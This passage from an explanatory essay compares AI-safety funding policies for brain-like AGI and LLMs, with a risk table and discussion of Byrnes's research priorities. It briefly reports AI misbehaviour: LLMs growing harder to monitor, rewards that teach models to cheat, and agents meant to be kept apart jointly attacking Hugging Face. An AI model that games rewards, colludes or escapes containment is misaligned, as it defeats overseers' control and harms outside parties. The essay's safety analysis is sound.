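Greaves isn't sure how deep the problem of cluelessness goes. People choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children also face good arguments on both sides and have no obvious way to weigh them, yet most manage to decide. Someone who froze every time would seem unwell. Funders face the same kind of choice, and they can't avoid it by doing nothing, because profit and habit would then determine which kind of AGI comes first. Cluelessness is a good reason to avoid a large, confident bet on one path,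 but it doesn't justify ending safety funding.

### Comparing the policies

The next table adds timing to the case of the funder with the 60 per cent estimate. It shows the change in risk, in percentage points, if a year of preparation lowers risk by 0.1 points or by 1 point.

| Change | Brain-like AGI first | Average delay | Risk if a year is worth 0.1 | Risk if a year is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
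| Brain-like research a fifth faster | +2.7 | −2 months | +0.23 | +0.39 |
| LLMs a fifth faster | −2.4 | −10 months | −0.11 | +0.60 |
| LLMs a fifth slower | +3.3 | +13 months | +0.16 | −0.84 |
| Both a fifth slower | 0 | +17 months | −0.14 | −1.39 |

McCaleb backs brain-like AGI as the safer design. His case depends on the belief that a system built on biological principles would tend to share human values. With the risk differences used here, speeding up brain-like research makes sense only for someone at least two-thirds confident that brain-like AGI is safer, or nearly 90 per cent confident if a year of preparation is worth 1 point. That much confidence is hard to justify before anyone has designed the system's motives.

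Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made the best-known case that LLMs are the safer design, but they didn't call for a race to build bigger models. Their argument depends on LLMs still having readable plans and plain-language goals when they reach AGI, and GPT-6 Astra is already harder to monitor than its predecessor. Even someone who agrees with them has little reason to speed up LLM development. In the table, speeding it up lowers the risk only if a year of preparation reduces risk by less than about a quarter of a point. For someone certain that brain-like AGI is 20 points riskier, that threshold rises only to 0.6 points.

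Slowing both paths scores best in the table if preparation time is worth a lot. The critic of brain emulation who hopes that treaties, professional norms and stigma could delay AGI holds roughly this view. For this to work, people would have to use the extra time well, and small groups with cheap computers would have to hold back too. If only the LLM companies held back, the result would be the third row, which is still an improvement when a year is worth 1 point. But if Byrnes is right that LLMs can't reach AGI, slowing them gains no time and may lead researchers to look for something that can.

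The remaining policy is to prepare for both paths without favouring either. Byrnes's diplomatic argument for it is that nobody knows which algorithm will produce AGI, so people should plan for every plausible candidate, and the brain's is surely one. The policy works only if researchers can do safety work before the systems exist and without bringing them closer. It also spreads few researchers thinly, which would be a waste if one path turned out to be a dead end. Byrnes doesn't divide his own time evenly, because he thinks LLMs won't lead to AGI.

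That objection would be stronger if researchers were already spread evenly between the two paths. Byrnes notes in *Conclusion* that nearly all spending on AGI safety goes to LLMs and governance, and well under 1 per cent to technical alignment work unrelated to LLMs. Moving 5 per cent of the total to that work would make its funding at least six times as big and cut the rest by about a twentieth. So preparing for both paths, and supporting any delay that covers both, looks like the best policy for most funders.

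### Work that helps on either path

Much of what Byrnes recommends for brain-like AGI would be useful for LLMs too. Reward function design is the clearest case, because LLM developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning and need rewards that don't teach a model to cheat. Byrnes complains that researchers have always been more interested in how to maximise a reward than in what it should be. He can name only a few good ideas, such as inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what someone wants from how they behave, and he would like dozens more.

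Developers on both paths also need secure places to train and test their systems. A brain-like AGI would start out knowing nothing and form its motives as it learned, so its developers would want to keep it off the internet. LLM developers need secure environments too, as OpenAI found when agents it meant to keep apart attacked Hugging Face together. Byrnes wants a sandbox so fast, convenient and compatible with ordinary training software that even careless programmers would use it. He isn't asking for one that could contain a superintelligence. He gives the idea three stars out of five, mostly because he doesn't know the area well.

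Byrnes gives the same rating to a huge, open database of concepts that people can understand. Cyc, an existing database, has hundreds of thousands of concepts, with a separate entry for each meaning of a word. Researchers could show a network labelled examples of a concept and look for the corresponding pattern of activity. This method could work on any neural network, however it learned. He thinks there may be a 50 per cent chance that AGI programmers wouldn't use such a database, or that it would be only marginally better than a mediocre one.

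A harder problem is what an AI should do when it can no longer get clear answers from its concepts. Suppose an AI that wants to be helpful meets a religious fundamentalist who believes in a false god. Talking him out of his faith fits some of what people mean by "helpful" and badly violates the rest. Both an LLM that learned the word from human writing and a brain-like AGI that had been rewarded for helping people would face this problem. Byrnes rates work on it at five stars but says he has no great ideas about it.

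Byrnes strongly advises researchers who want to take up such problems not to reshape them to please a funder or a thesis committee, as he tried to do early on. He ended up blogging about AGI safety in the little time left by a full-time job and two young children, and thinks this was far more useful than working all day on the best compromise project he could find.

Some protections don't depend on how an AGI works. Better computer security would make it harder for either kind of AGI to steal money or chips, and defences against engineered pandemics would protect people whether the attacker was an LLM, a brain-like AGI or a person. Byrnes doubts that these defences would hold for long against a superintelligence, but they could still stop a weaker system or limit the damage it did.
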